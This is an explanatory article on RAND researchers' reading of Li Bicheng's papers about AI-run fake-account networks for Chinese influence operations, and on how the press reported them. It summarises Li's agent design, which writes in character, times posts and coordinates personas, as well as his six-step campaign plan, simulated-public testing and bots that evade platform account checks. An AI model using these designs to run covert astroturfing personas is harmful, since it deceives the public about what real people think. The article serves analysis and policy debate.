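# Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga on Li Bicheng and Chinese military interest in AI-run social media manipulation

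## The 2023 TIME essay and its argument

Li Bicheng is a Chinese researcher who has spent most of his career at military institutes and has written since at least 2016 about how to steer public opinion online. In 2019 he proposed doing so with a network of fake accounts controlled by artificial intelligence. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and William Marcellino brought his papers to a general readership in a TIME essay, *The U.S. Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, published on 5 October 2023. Both were researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US Department of Defense. They argued that the papers foreshadow a wave of AI-run manipulation by China, and that Washington should act before the November 2024 elections.

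Readers of the essay can easily confuse three questions: what Li wrote, what the Chinese military wants or is able to do, and what China has done. The authors had Li's own texts to show what he wrote, but they largely had to infer what the military intends and what China would do with the technology.

### The authors and their terms

Beauchamp-Mustafaga studies Chinese military strategy. Before joining RAND, he edited *China Brief*, a biweekly publication that draws on Chinese-language sources. In 2021 he and Jessica Drun published an article there, *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan*. They said that analysts of Chinese manipulation in Taiwan had looked mostly at its impact and had overlooked how the Chinese Communist Party became interested in it and prepared for it. He made the same point more generally to a congressional commission in February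 2024. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), he distinguished the inputs to Chinese manipulation, meaning the planning and research behind it, from the outputs that people observe on the platforms. He said that anyone who works only from outputs is reconstructing intent after the fact from incomplete material, which is why Li Bicheng's journal articles interest him.

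Marcellino began as a sociolinguist and a corpus linguist, someone who studies language through large collections of text, according to RAND's *AI, ChatGPT, and Language as Technology* (2023). At RAND he develops text-analysis software and helps lead its work on specialised language models, according to his Poynter biography.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party rather than a national army. Its first duty is to keep the Party in power, which is one reason it is concerned with public opinion at home and abroad. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a target audience believes or does. Base 311, which has historically targeted Taiwan, is the only PLA unit that outside researchers know to be dedicated to this work. Other Chinese bodies, including the Party's propaganda department and the ministries of state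 security and public security, also run influence operations.

A persona is a fake online identity with a consistent character, run by a person or a program. Social bots are accounts run partly or entirely by software, and manipulators have used them since at least 2010. Astroturfing means using fake accounts to make an opinion look widely held. It worried the two authors most because it can mislead people about what their fellow citizens think even when no single post contains a falsehood.

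### From one researcher to a forecast

The essay opens with Li's 2019 proposal for a network of "intelligent agents", his term for software-run personas, realistic enough to shape consensus on matters the Party cares about. The authors give their own example of such a matter, China's handling of COVID-19, which came after Li's article appeared in June 2019. They add that a few years earlier Li had called for China to get better at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance". The second is the official Chinese term for steering what the public thinks.

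They then argue that Li matters because he is "no outlier" but "the ultimate insider." They cite his long career at the PLA's top research institute for information warfare, his publication of the 2019 proposal in one of the military's leading academic journals, and his connection to Base 311. (By 2023 he listed a civilian university as his employer.) They conclude that his articles should therefore be seen as a "harbinger" of a flood of AI-assisted Chinese operations.

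The argument depends mostly on that step, which is a large one. Li's standing makes it likely that people in the military read him and shared his concerns. It does not show that anyone built what he described, because armed forces publish many more concepts than they field. To get from the papers to the flood, the authors need further evidence that China wants this capability and that an obstacle to it has now gone. Most of the rest of the essay supplies that evidence.

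They begin with China's unimpressive operations in 2023. Meta had just reported on a large pro-Beijing network. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of its fake accounts, and the operators had spent about $3,000 on advertisements. They had also bought artificial engagement from click farms in Vietnam and Brazil, so the follower count is a poor guide to how many people were reading. The authors judged that humans still ran the effort and that its real-world results were marginal.

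They argued that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, would change the economics of social media manipulation. The older method needs people to write and post, and then money to promote the posts. With a generative system the cost is largely fixed, because an operator builds it once and lets it fill the web. Their example is an experiment reported by *Wired*, in which a researcher using the alias Nea Paw built a fully autonomous account from off-the-shelf AI tools for $400. The account posted across the internet with links to articles and references to named journalists, all of it fabricated.

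The authors cite the $400 figure to show how cheap it has become to build "such a model", but Paw built his system on top of models that others had already trained. Training those models is expensive; GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $100 million to develop. The experiment does show that an operator with access to somebody else's model can produce convincing material for almost nothing. It does not show whether that material would get real people to care, which is mainly where the Meta network had failed.

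The essay cites remarks by Xi Jinping as evidence of what China wants. In January 2019, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that it was necessary to study how AI could be used to gather, produce and distribute news, in order to guide public opinion better. At another session in May 2021, he called for China to "create a favorable external public opinion environment", with more compelling narratives and content better tailored to particular audiences. These remarks show that the leadership wants influence abroad and expects technology to help. But they concern the news media and external propaganda in general, and neither mentions covert accounts. The "AI editorial departments" that state media set up afterwards seem to have worked mostly on automatic video editing and synthetic newsreaders.

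PLA researchers have discussed making "synthetic information", false content built partly from genuine material, since at least 2005, including for "explosive political news" about an adversary. They have also complained for years that the PLA has too few people who know foreign languages and cultures well. This is probably the strongest part of the case for expecting change, because the military's own researchers have identified a weakness that language models can relieve. Machine translation could already turn Chinese into passable English, but sounding like somebody from Pittsburgh, with the right jokes and grievances, is much harder, and China's censorship of the foreign internet has kept its propagandists from learning how. The essay also cites a Microsoft report from the previous month, on China-affiliated accounts using AI-generated images, as support for its concern.

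### The RAND paper behind the essay

Most of this reasoning comes from a longer study that RAND had published in September, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) drafted it in February 2023, updated it lightly in May, and warned that it would be out of date by the time it appeared. Language models were already improving quickly. They could take in two to four pages of text at a time when drafting began and eight pages by May, and one model could reportedly take in forty.

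The paper sorts social media manipulation into three generations, numbered 1.0 to 3.0, by how the operators make their content.

| Generation | Technology | What the accounts do | What gives them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Basic programming | Post text that people have mostly written, with no tailoring | Ceaseless output and no meaningful conversation |
| 2.0 | Early machine learning | Keep natural hours, borrow material from the web, manage brief exchanges, spread deepfake videos | Repeated content, and visible flaws in the fakes |
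| 3.0 | Generative AI | Write tailored posts, make their own pictures, answer other users, coordinate with one another | Much less, though long conversations may still expose them |

The boundary between generations 2.0 and 3.0 is partly a matter of judgement. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledge that deepfakes are technically generative AI too, but they consider the newer language models different enough to count separately. They placed all of China's then-known uses of AI in generation 2.0, including AI-made profile pictures and videos with synthetic presenters.

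Their main claim about 3.0 is that the messenger improves more than the message. They see better forgeries and better-written lies as incremental gains. The change they call radical is a mass of accounts that each look like a person: someone who posts about last week's game, shares a photograph of the dog, replies sensibly to others, and only now and then mentions politics. Earlier operators had to choose between convincing accounts, which took human labour, and cheap ones, which were easy to spot. Generative AI removes most of the labour, so an operator can run many convincing accounts, and their varied posts lack the repetition that often helped platforms catch botnets. Language models could also take over some of the management, such as scheduling posts and revising plans along the way.

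From this the authors predicted that the use of bots for astroturfing would increase dramatically. Paid advertising and payments to influencers might decline, since an operator who can generate a convincing crowd has less need to pay for one. They were unsure about memes, where a human sense of humor may still matter more than speed.

The cost argument assumes that labour was what limited China and that convincing accounts change minds. The RAND paper is more guarded about both assumptions than the essay is. It calls the first unclear and, on the second, acknowledges that nobody knew how much social media campaigns achieve, however convincing they are. Renée DiResta, who commented on the paper before publication, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but her *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treats their influence on public opinion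 as an open question.

### What the authors wanted done

The essay proposes two remedies, both based on the premise that generative AI is everywhere and that no regulation will ever cover all of it. Social media platforms should remove fake accounts more aggressively and make new ones harder to open. The US government should consider tightening its export controls on advanced chips to better cover the hardware needed to train large language models.

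The advice about accounts follows from the RAND paper's analysis. Tools for detecting AI-written text were crude in 2023, and a user could defeat them by asking the model to vary its vocabulary. If platforms cannot recognise the content, they can still target the accounts that deliver it, and the supply of accounts may become what limits an operator. The paper also discussed having platforms check users' identities much as banks do, which the essay leaves out. Such checks would directly reduce the advantage of scale, but they would sacrifice the anonymity that protects unpopular speech.

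Export controls fit the threat less well. They can slow the training of large new models, but the essay warns of what operators can do with models that already exist, and Meta's LLaMA had leaked onto the internet within days of its limited release. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in 2024 that the PLA would not need the best models, and that even the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for its basic needs. His recommendations there did not include chip controls.

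In October 2023 the Chinese government issued a "Global AI Governance Initiative" that opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' affairs. Beauchamp-Mustafaga responded in RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023) that "China is lying." But he saw President Biden's upcoming meeting with Xi in San Francisco as a chance to propose that each country promise not to use AI to influence the other's population. He did not expect Beijing to keep the promise, given its record on an earlier agreement about commercial cybertheft, but thought it would let Washington publicly hold China to its word. He also wrote that generative AI did not change the likelihood of Chinese interference in the 2024 election, but would make it more effective if Beijing attempted it. This claim is more careful than the TIME essay's "harbinger" because it separates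 the capability from the decision to use it.

The testimony of February 2024 has the fullest list. Beauchamp-Mustafaga recommended that:

- platforms require users to label AI-generated content, and ideally develop tools to label it automatically;
- the government invest in detection as a long-term project, and in watermarks or similar methods of proving that official statements are authentic;
- federal employees receive training in recognising fake content, with support for media literacy among the public;
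- the intelligence agencies commit in advance to a declassified assessment of the 2024 election, and the government publish a yearly report on foreign attempts to influence Americans;
- Washington encourage Taiwan to share more of what it knows, and raise AI-driven manipulation in talks with Beijing.

He also asked for an independent review of the US government's information campaigns. PLA writers often cite American operations to justify Chinese ones, and he thought the American campaigns might be doing more to provoke China than to help the United States.

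Both authors have continued to work on the subject, and with three colleagues they published *Dr. Li Bicheng* (2024), a RAND report on Li's work that the Policy Commons catalogue lists at 183 pages. Beauchamp-Mustafaga is still at RAND, now as a senior policy researcher, and is a professor at the RAND School of Public Policy. He also wrote a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, that cites the report on Li. The paper's web page also names Jenny Town, a programme director there, but the Stimson Center's list of work on AI security gives him as the author.

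In *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) restated the argument about language and cost. He wrote that language models now offer China a good and cheap answer to its shortage of linguists, which will probably widen its choice of targets. Beijing has concentrated on Taiwan and the United States, but it can now afford to do more against South Korea, Japan and the Philippines, regardless of its relations with them. He judged that Chinese activity against South Korea had so far been limited in scale and effect. Among other things, he advised Seoul to publish a yearly report on foreign influence, much like the one he had asked of Washington two years earlier.

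## What Li Bicheng's papers propose

In a 2019 article, Li Bicheng complained that fake accounts were unconvincing because their "post generation is mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences" (translation by Marcellino and colleagues). An account posing as a retired teacher would sound like one posing as a young mechanic, so platforms could easily spot and delete their posts. Much of his published work since then has tried to fix this.

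It is less clear whose accounts he meant. Marcellino and colleagues present the remark as a criticism of bots and trolls in general. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the congressional commission in 2024 that Li was describing the PLA's own shortcomings. If so, Li was also confirming that the PLA already ran such accounts. The sentence they both quote fits either reading.

Li publishes mostly in Chinese, and English-language accounts of his work rely on passages that RAND's researchers have chosen and translated. Their 2023 paper used four of his articles, three from *National Defense Technology*, a Chinese military journal, and one from a computing journal. Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues surveyed his work much more widely in *Dr. Li Bicheng* (2024). In *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, Yang (2024) puts his output at more than 220 articles in Chinese journals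 and more than 20 English papers for international conferences.

### The 2016 model

In October 2016 Li published *Model for a System of Online Public Opinion Struggle and Countermeasures*. "Struggle" is the Party's term for a contest with hostile forces over what people believe. Xi Jinping had called for "launching a public opinion struggle" in a 2013 speech, so Li was working on a problem the leadership had already raised.

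The two aims quoted in the TIME essay, "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", come from this article. Guidance is broader, since an operator can steer opinion with true stories as well as invented ones. Marcellino and colleagues consider the article the clearest statement of Li's aims. They also list it among the Chinese military writings that describe a use for partly genuine "synthetic information". Li was therefore interested in deceiving people online before he designed an AI to do it.

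Li has presented the work as defensive. In a passage that The Washington Times (2024) quotes without a date, he accuses the West of an "online ideological offensive toward China" that aims to separate the Party from the people and topple the country. He also thought that China's own campaigns were less effective than American ones and needed reform.

### The 2019 design

The article with the complaint about mechanical posts is *Intelligent Agent Model for Online Public Opinion Guidance*, which Li published in June 2019 with Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao. One of his co-authors worked at Base 311. They gave the intelligent agent five capabilities:

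1. It receives a description of the current state of opinion, along with orders, from a command-and-control centre.
2. It selects text-generation models to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and writes posts that fit a character.
3. It adjusts its timing and methods to what people are currently saying online.
4. It publishes the posts, following the habits that its designers have set for that character.
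5. It coordinates with other agents.

In an invented example, a small island country is debating whether to lease a harbour to a Chinese company. The command centre sends the agents a summary of the online debate, in which most people oppose the lease, and orders them to make support look common, in a calm tone. Each agent picks a model that suits the subject and the tone, and drafts posts in character. One poses as a retired docker who remembers when the harbour was busy, and another as a café owner who would like more customers. Then the agents check what people are discussing that day. A storm has just hit and nobody is talking about the harbour, so they wait. When the debate resumes, each agent posts at its usual hours and in its usual manner. The agents also coordinate, so the café owner replies to the docker, and a passing reader sees what looks like two neighbours starting to support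 the lease.

The design's approach to the second capability is outdated. Li and his co-authors seem to have assumed that the agent would choose a separate model for each job. A single modern language model can change its subject, style and tone on request, which makes that part of the system much simpler to build. Marcellino and colleagues expected generative AI to help most with writing the posts, and possibly with timing, publishing and coordination too.

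They fairly credit Li with predicting what AI would have to do before online persuasion could work at full strength, though he did not predict how AI would become able to do it. People already knew that bots should behave more like humans, and by 2016 some did, in the limited way of the RAND paper's generation 2.0. Li's design was newer in that it combined timing, coordination and writing in character in one system under central orders. He was proposing this system, and RAND's accounts of the article do not mention a working version.

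The five capabilities don't tie the agent to any subject or country, and the COVID-19 example in the TIME essay is not Li's. The list also doesn't show whether Li had foreigners in mind, since Chinese officials speak of "guidance" for domestic audiences too. Better evidence on that point comes from the work of Hu Huaping, who, according to The Washington Times, later studied how social media affected Donald Trump's impeachment. The RAND team concluded from Hu's work that he was trying to generate content tailored to American political debate.

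### Testing messages on a simulated public

The 2019 agent can read opinion and respond to it, but none of its five capabilities can determine whether its posts changed anybody's mind. Opinion about the harbour might shift because of the agents or because the company promised to hire locally.

Li published the next article in the series, *Simulation Deduction Model and System Construction for Intelligent Online Public Opinion Guidance*, in October 2020 with Xiong Yao, Huang Tao and Pan Le. Chinese speakers use the word translated as "deduction" (推演) for playing out a scenario, as in a war game.

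The diagram that RAND adapted to explain Li's system also comes from this article. Its inputs are models trained in advance and orders that set a theme, a tone and a style. Both feed the part that generates posts. Another part chooses the timing and method and coordinates delivery of the finished posts to "various websites". Marcellino and colleagues titled the diagram a vision of "generative AI–driven" manipulation. When Beauchamp-Mustafaga reproduced it for the commission five months later, he called it only "AI-driven", which suits a diagram from 2020 better. The diagram shows how the parts should connect but does not establish that anyone had connected them.

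The 2024 RAND report describes a more ambitious test environment, which Yang says Chinese state-backed researchers were still developing. The researchers call it a "supernetwork", a network science term for a network made up of several linked networks, such as one of people and another of the opinions they hold. It draws on real-world data, cognitive science and network modelling. It is meant to show, before anyone posts AI-written content, whether that content would move opinion in the intended direction.

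In the harbour case, the researchers would build an artificial population that resembles the island's internet users, release the docker's posts into it, and watch whether and how support for the lease spreads. They could then change the posts and run the test again. Simulation would be useful because real campaigns are slow, risk exposure, and rarely produce a clear result.

The simulated people react according to rules that the researchers gave them. If those rules overstate how easily a stranger's post can sway someone, simulated campaigns will succeed more often than real ones would. The only way to correct this is to compare the simulation's forecasts with what real people did, which requires good data on the target audience. Marcellino and colleagues point out that China has vast surveillance capacity at home and may have access to data from Chinese-owned platforms such as TikTok. Even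 so, a model that accurately predicts how users in Chengdu behave may do poorly with users in Ohio. The published accounts include no comparison between the supernetwork's forecasts and a real campaign.

### Emotion in generated text

In January 2023 Li and Gong Zhenkai published *Affective Text Generation with Hard Constraints*, on making a language model express emotion better. A hard constraint is a condition the output must meet exactly, typically that it contains particular words. The subject matches the second capability of 2019, in which the agent has to write in the emotional tone its orders specify.

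For this article the two researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google trained in 2018, which means they trained it further for their own purpose. BERT learned language by filling in missing words, and engineers have used it more for searching and classifying text than for writing it. Marcellino and colleagues therefore place the research in the generation of technology before ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released weeks before the article came out. They expected Li to move on to the newer models.

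Of the four articles, this one offers the clearest evidence that Li's group built something, though it was a single, dated component. The component also has many innocent uses, such as making a customer-service chatbot sound sympathetic. It looks like part of an influence system mainly because of what Li had published earlier.

Li was open about that purpose elsewhere. In a 2023 article quoted by The Washington Times, he wrote that opinion guidance now required "automatically generating a large number of posts". According to Yang, he acknowledged that year that artificial posting was still inefficient and that China still depended on human labour. He hoped AI would replace the "50 Cent Army", the commentators who supposedly earn half a yuan for each pro-government post.

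Four years after designing the intelligent agent, then, Li was still describing the problem it should have solved. He may have known of secret work that he could not mention, but his published writing does not describe a finished system.

### The campaign around the agent

The agent fits into a larger six-step process that Li laid out for an entire influence campaign. Yang and The Washington Times both reproduce this process from the 2024 report, but neither gives the date of the article it comes from. The match with the 2019 design in the last column is approximate.

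| Step | What it involves | Nearest part of the 2019 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and acquire key information | Mining large data sets and monitoring opinion online | The description of opinion that arrives with the orders |
| 2. Prepare and select media | Choosing among channels such as email, forums, microblogs, Facebook and X | None |
| 3. Produce content for each platform | Making text, images and sound for particular audiences | Writing posts in character |
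| 4. Choose timing and delivery | Deciding when, how and in what order to release the content | Adjusting timing and method, and publishing |
| 5. Strengthen dissemination | Pushing the message from several sources to form "hot spots" | Coordinating with other agents |
| 6. Shape the environment | Extending the influence already gained | None |

The plan covers images, video and audio as well as written posts. Li calls the content "ammunition", and he wanted techniques for stitching images and video together and for imitating a chosen person's voice against a convincing background. He also wanted to block hostile content. China can do that on its own platforms but not on Facebook, so parts of the plan make sense only for domestic use. However, the plan also includes Facebook and X, which suggests a foreign audience. China blocked both in 2009, so an operator who posts there is mostly addressing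 people outside the mainland.

Li also wanted social bots to do things that have little to do with persuasion. In another passage quoted by The Washington Times, the bots would first defeat the checks that platforms run on accounts. They would then gather information about users and their connections, undermine the other side's opinion leaders, and bury its useful information under redundant material. Li's goal was "comprehensively disrupting the enemy's information order". This is cruder than making two neighbours appear to agree about a harbour, and probably easier, because burying a discussion depends less on convincing characters.

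An "online public opinion struggle command and control center" would organise the whole campaign. Li planned to keep people in charge but eliminate most of the human work of writing and posting. The 2019 agent divides the work in the same way. People decide what the public should think, and the software determines how to phrase it and when to post. There is also a political reason to keep supervisors. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission, generative AI can produce statements that the Party finds unacceptable, even in a covert campaign meant for foreigners.

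In a chapter on the technical merits of Li's research and what generative AI means for it, Smith and colleagues argue that the language models of 2024 were good enough to run his automated guidance system. They write that generative AI "has finally delivered the technical capability to realize Li's early vision". If so, that capability was missing when he published the design in 2019, and it came from the general progress of language models rather than from his own experiments with BERT. Their judgment concerns whether a machine could do the writing and posting. Li's operators would still be guessing which posts work unless they also had a tested simulation of a foreign public, which a language model does not provide.

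## What the papers show about the Chinese military, and how the press reported them

Li Bicheng's papers forecast Chinese operations only if the PLA wants what he designed, can build it, and actually builds it. RAND's researchers have fairly good evidence that people in the PLA want it and a strong argument that China could build it, but they have acknowledged having no direct evidence of the PLA using it.

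### The case for reading Li as a guide to the PLA

Li worked at PLA research institutes until 2016. Other military researchers shared his interest in fake accounts. In 2018, the year before he published his design, researchers at Base 311, the PLA's influence unit, published at least two articles on social media. In one, quoted by Marcellino and colleagues, the researchers urged the PLA to "speed up the research" on real-time propaganda for social platforms, synthetic voices and the tracking of public sentiment. In another, probably a how-to guide for manipulating Facebook, they recommended joining existing online communities, chatting about harmless subjects without drawing attention, and introducing the political message when the moment was right.

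Both articles are better evidence of intent than Li's, because their authors belonged to the unit that would do the work. The first appeared in October 2018, a month before local elections in which Taiwan accused the PLA of interfering through fake accounts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the article likely reflected preparations for that interference, partly because its authors mentioned platforms popular in Taiwan. But Taiwan's government gave no specific public evidence for its accusation, so the argument depends heavily on timing.

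Li's 2019 article, co-written with a Base 311 researcher, followed within months. Marcellino and his co-authors cite this as evidence of Li's "special importance" within the PLA. One joint article shows contact and probably a shared interest, but it is weak evidence that Li was important there.

Other military writers have asked for much the same tools. In 2022 two PLA researchers wrote that China "must have the courage to use social bots" against Western smears, and should flood the enemy's social networks with posts. In April 2023 researchers at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA described bots built on ChatGPT that could take on personalities and political leanings, hold long conversations, and avoid detection better than human commentators. Their description is close to Li's 2019 design, and they might plausibly help to build such a system.

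Fewer people are writing such articles than the number of articles suggests. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, the April 2023 article's lead author reused it under a new title within months. He says the same happened with another article, which he quotes at length.

The best reason to study papers like these is that they appear early. The Base 311 articles and Li's design were published four or five years before language models could do what they described. Even after an operation has been exposed, investigators often cannot tell which Chinese organisation ran it. The drawback is that readers cannot tell, when a plan is published, whether anyone will carry it out.

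### Li's employer and his funding

The TIME essay calls Li "the ultimate insider" but leaves out that he moved in 2016 to Huaqiao University, a civilian institution. The university lists him as a professor, and he gives it as his affiliation on his papers. His 2019, 2020 and 2023 articles all came after the move, so he was a university professor writing with military colleagues when he produced the design that opens the essay.

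RAND's researchers had disclosed this elsewhere. In an endnote to their 2023 paper, Marcellino and colleagues call Li a career PLA researcher who likely still has military ties, given his joint research with PLA organisations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the congressional commission that Li no longer claims a PLA affiliation but still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding.

The claim about funding is harder to confirm. The testimony names no military grant and refers readers to the 2023 paper, whose notes list only two grants, both from the National Social Science Fund, a civilian state programme. The grant numbers begin with 14 and 19. If those digits give the year of the award, as they usually do for this fund, Li won the first grant while still at a military institute, so such grants reveal little about whom he was working for. Smith and colleagues' later report on his career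 has separate sections on his funding and the 2016 move.

Still, a civilian affiliation doesn't rule out military ties. The Facebook guide lists its authors' employer as Huayi Broadcasting Corporation, a well-known front for Base 311. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian institutions do work for the armed forces. It is reasonable to infer from Li's choice of co-authors that his ties continued. But readers of the essay could not tell that this was an inference, because they did not know that he had left.

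### Does the PLA want this?

Specialists give much more weight to official PLA texts, which state the institution's position, than to journal articles, which state only the views of the people who signed them. The table lists PLA writings roughly from most to least authoritative, though the order of the last two rows is approximate.

| Kind of writing | Whose view it represents | What it contains on this subject |
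|---|---|---|
| Official glossary of military terms (2011) | The PLA as a whole | No definition of "cognitive domain operations" |
| *Science of Military Strategy* (2020 edition) | The PLA's National Defense University | A list of new domains of war, including space, the deep sea and biology, but not cognition |
| Leading military journal and *PLA Daily* newspaper | Mostly individual authors, in prominent outlets | A 2020 article on how cheap deepfakes have become; 2023 commentaries both keen and doubtful about generative AI |
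| Technical and trade journals | Individual authors | Li's 2019 design, Base 311's call for research, and the 2022 call for social bots |

"Cognitive domain operations" is the newer Chinese military term for efforts to shape how an adversary thinks and decides, including through social media. Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers it the PLA's main concept for online influence. The term became popular only after 2011, and he expects later editions of the glossary to include it. He also says that a group of researchers sees cognition as the new focus of warfare, but that this is not yet the official view.

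Li's design is in the bottom row. It appeared in a journal that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology publishes. Military editors therefore thought the article worth printing, but that does not mean a commander approved it.

A 2021 article shows how hard it is to infer intent, even from a working experiment. Researchers from the same university and the Strategic Support Force, the branch that then ran the PLA's cyber and information operations, trained several models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians. They used the models to predict how favourable 20 senators and governors were to China, and had intelligence analysts check the results. The researchers said they wanted to help analysts assess American politicians and future US-China relations, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that the research appeared aimed at finding candidates for Beijing to support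 or oppose.

He may be right. US intelligence had reported that Chinese officials had standing guidance to counter politicians they saw as hostile and support friendly ones. But any foreign ministry wants to know which senators are friendly, and most would use that information for ordinary diplomacy.

Much of the PLA literature on generative AI is about defence. PLA writers worry that Western models will teach Chinese users Western values, or that Washington will use AI to undermine the Party. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that PLA writers often write about threats and that this does not rule out offensive use. He is right, but the hypothesis of offensive intent is then hard to disprove, because a call for bots counts as evidence for it and a warning about American bots does not count against it.

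Together, the articles are good evidence that some PLA researchers want AI-run accounts and that Base 311 was interested in the methods such accounts would use. They do not show that the PLA's leadership has decided to use such accounts.

### Could the PLA build it?

Yang quoted the 2024 RAND report's assessment that "China likely has the capacity to operationalize the system." Beauchamp-Mustafaga had given reasons to think so earlier that year. The PLA could download an open model such as Falcon or the leaked version of Meta's LLaMA, or get around OpenAI's block on Chinese internet addresses. Chinese organisations were also developing an estimated 130 language models.

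Researchers close to the PLA had been less confident. In their April 2023 article on ChatGPT bots, they reported that Chinese companies were two or three years behind ChatGPT, and that the military industry's own models lagged far behind the companies'. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought the estimate might already be out of date by February 2024. It certainly is now, since by late 2026 the best models anyone can download and run are Chinese, so the PLA need not depend on a leaked American one.

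Adapting a model to a particular audience is also fairly easy. Marcellino and colleagues estimated that about a hundred labelled examples might be enough to teach a language model to write like a particular kind of person. Military researchers have already adapted a model on a larger scale. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li (not Li Bicheng) and colleagues (2024) collected about 100,000 dialogue records and used them to train LLaMA-13B further to answer military questions. Two team members worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the article appeared in the journal that had published Li Bicheng's design. The work shows that PLA researchers can modify a foreign model, though it has nothing to do with influence operations.

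Even with a good model, the PLA would still have to integrate it into its organisation. PLA information warfare researchers have complained that units do not share data with one another, which would make it harder to tailor posts or measure their effects. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Marcellino co-wrote, describes integration as the key to the PLA's wider plans for AI. The remaining obstacles are probably organisational, and journal articles provide little evidence of whether the PLA has overcome them.

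### Has the PLA adopted it?

In February 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission there was "no direct evidence" of the PLA using generative AI for online influence operations. He offered three possible explanations: open sources might not reveal it, the PLA might be slow to adopt new technology, or it might have decided the technology was not worth pursuing.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga noted that Strategic Support Force researchers, who would probably support any such project, had published relatively little on generative AI. One article he found repeated familiar concerns and proposed no development work. The lack of papers could mean that no such work was under way, but people building a covert tool would also have good reason not to publish. China has since broken up the force and moved its information warfare section into a new Cyberspace Force. The change is likely to speed up the adoption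 of AI, according to The Washington Times's account of RAND's 2024 report.

PLA writers had doubts about the technology. Hu Xiaofeng, a prominent PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that people should neither underestimate nor overestimate generative AI, and listed problems with training data, trust and transparency. A *PLA Daily* article the next month described full military application as still relatively far off. Another noted that the models struggle with puns and historical allusions, which a convincing persona would need to handle.

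The Party's censorship is another obstacle. Chinese experts have described asking ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from and getting the answer "China", which the PLA would not want its covert accounts to post. The PLA could train a politically reliable model instead, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga expected the restrictions to make it perform worse. Chinese covert campaigns have generally kept to the Party's approved narratives, so operators may not be free to say what would persuade foreigners.

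Despite these caveats, he ended by telling the commission that the question was "not whether the PLA will adopt generative AI" but how quickly and how well. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the PLA might have decided against it. He also assumed that the PLA was relatively good at online influence, partly because investigators had so rarely attributed operations to it. But the rarity of attributions could also mean that the PLA was not very active.

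Purchasing records are better evidence of adoption than journal articles because they show what an organisation is prepared to pay for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It covered command, surveillance and targeting rather than influence operations, but the same method could be applied to those. In company documents, the Chinese firm GoLaxy claims that front-line units of the Strategic Support Force were using parts of its opinion-guidance system. This bears more directly on influence operations, although GoLaxy was promoting its own product and writing before ChatGPT existed.

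### What the press made of it

Most of the coverage concerned RAND's longer studies and Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony rather than the TIME essay. Three of the accounts appeared in September 2023, before the essay came out. All three covered the paper in which Marcellino and colleagues wrote that they "do not have evidence that Beijing is currently using generative AI" to produce and publish social media posts, but none reported that statement.

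Defense One's *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* reported that Li "was tasked with finding military applications for AI". The RAND paper says that he led a research effort, but not that anyone assigned it to him. Defense One also reported that Li complained that bots could not answer simple biographical questions, but that complaint is not in the passage RAND translated. The article did include a useful caveat from a press briefing: the researchers had no specific information that Taiwan would be a major target.

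The Washington Times (2023) did not mention Li, but it accurately described Base 311's Facebook guide, including RAND's uncertainty about its purpose. An editorial in the Taipei Times went further and said RAND had "found that China is developing ways" to use tools like ChatGPT to influence perceptions of Taiwan. It also suggested that Taiwan's military might use AI to look for ways to compromise China's critical infrastructure, which would be crucial in a conflict. RAND had recommended removing fake accounts, improving detection and talking to Beijing.

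The Washington Times (2024) reported on the testimony that February, writing that "China's military believes" generative AI could make influence operations cheaper, quicker and harder to detect. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had taken that comparison from a single June 2023 article. The newspaper left out his statement that there was no direct evidence of adoption, though it called Chinese use of the technology in American politics an open question.

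The largest errors came in October 2024, in coverage of RAND's long report on Li. The Washington Times presented Li's proposal as a military programme, writing that, according to the report, the PLA "has begun using AI" and Li was leading the military into adopting it. Near the end, the article quoted RAND's much weaker claim that the PLA and probably other Chinese bodies "have expressed interest in developing such a capability." The newspaper also reported that AI had greatly increased the impact of PLA operations, but then quoted a US intelligence official who called AI "not yet a revolutionary influence tool".

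It also reported that investigators had caught the PLA using ChatGPT with Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing network of fake accounts. The closest RAND wording it gives is that "Beijing" was trying to use such models covertly, which could mean any part of the Chinese state. Yang's article on the same report for *The Epoch Times*, also carried by NTD, called Spamouflage a Party-led initiative and did not link it to the PLA. American attributions point to the Chinese police. In April 2023, US prosecutors charged officers of the Ministry of Public Security over a covert social media operation that researchers connect with Spamouflage, and that August, Meta linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

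Yang was more careful about how far the work had progressed. Her headline describes the military as aiming to use AI, and she kept RAND's point that the PLA is only one of many likely actors. But she also wrote that Li "is believed to be at least partly responsible for managing these campaigns", without saying who believes it. His papers describe a command centre for such campaigns, but that doesn't show that he runs one.

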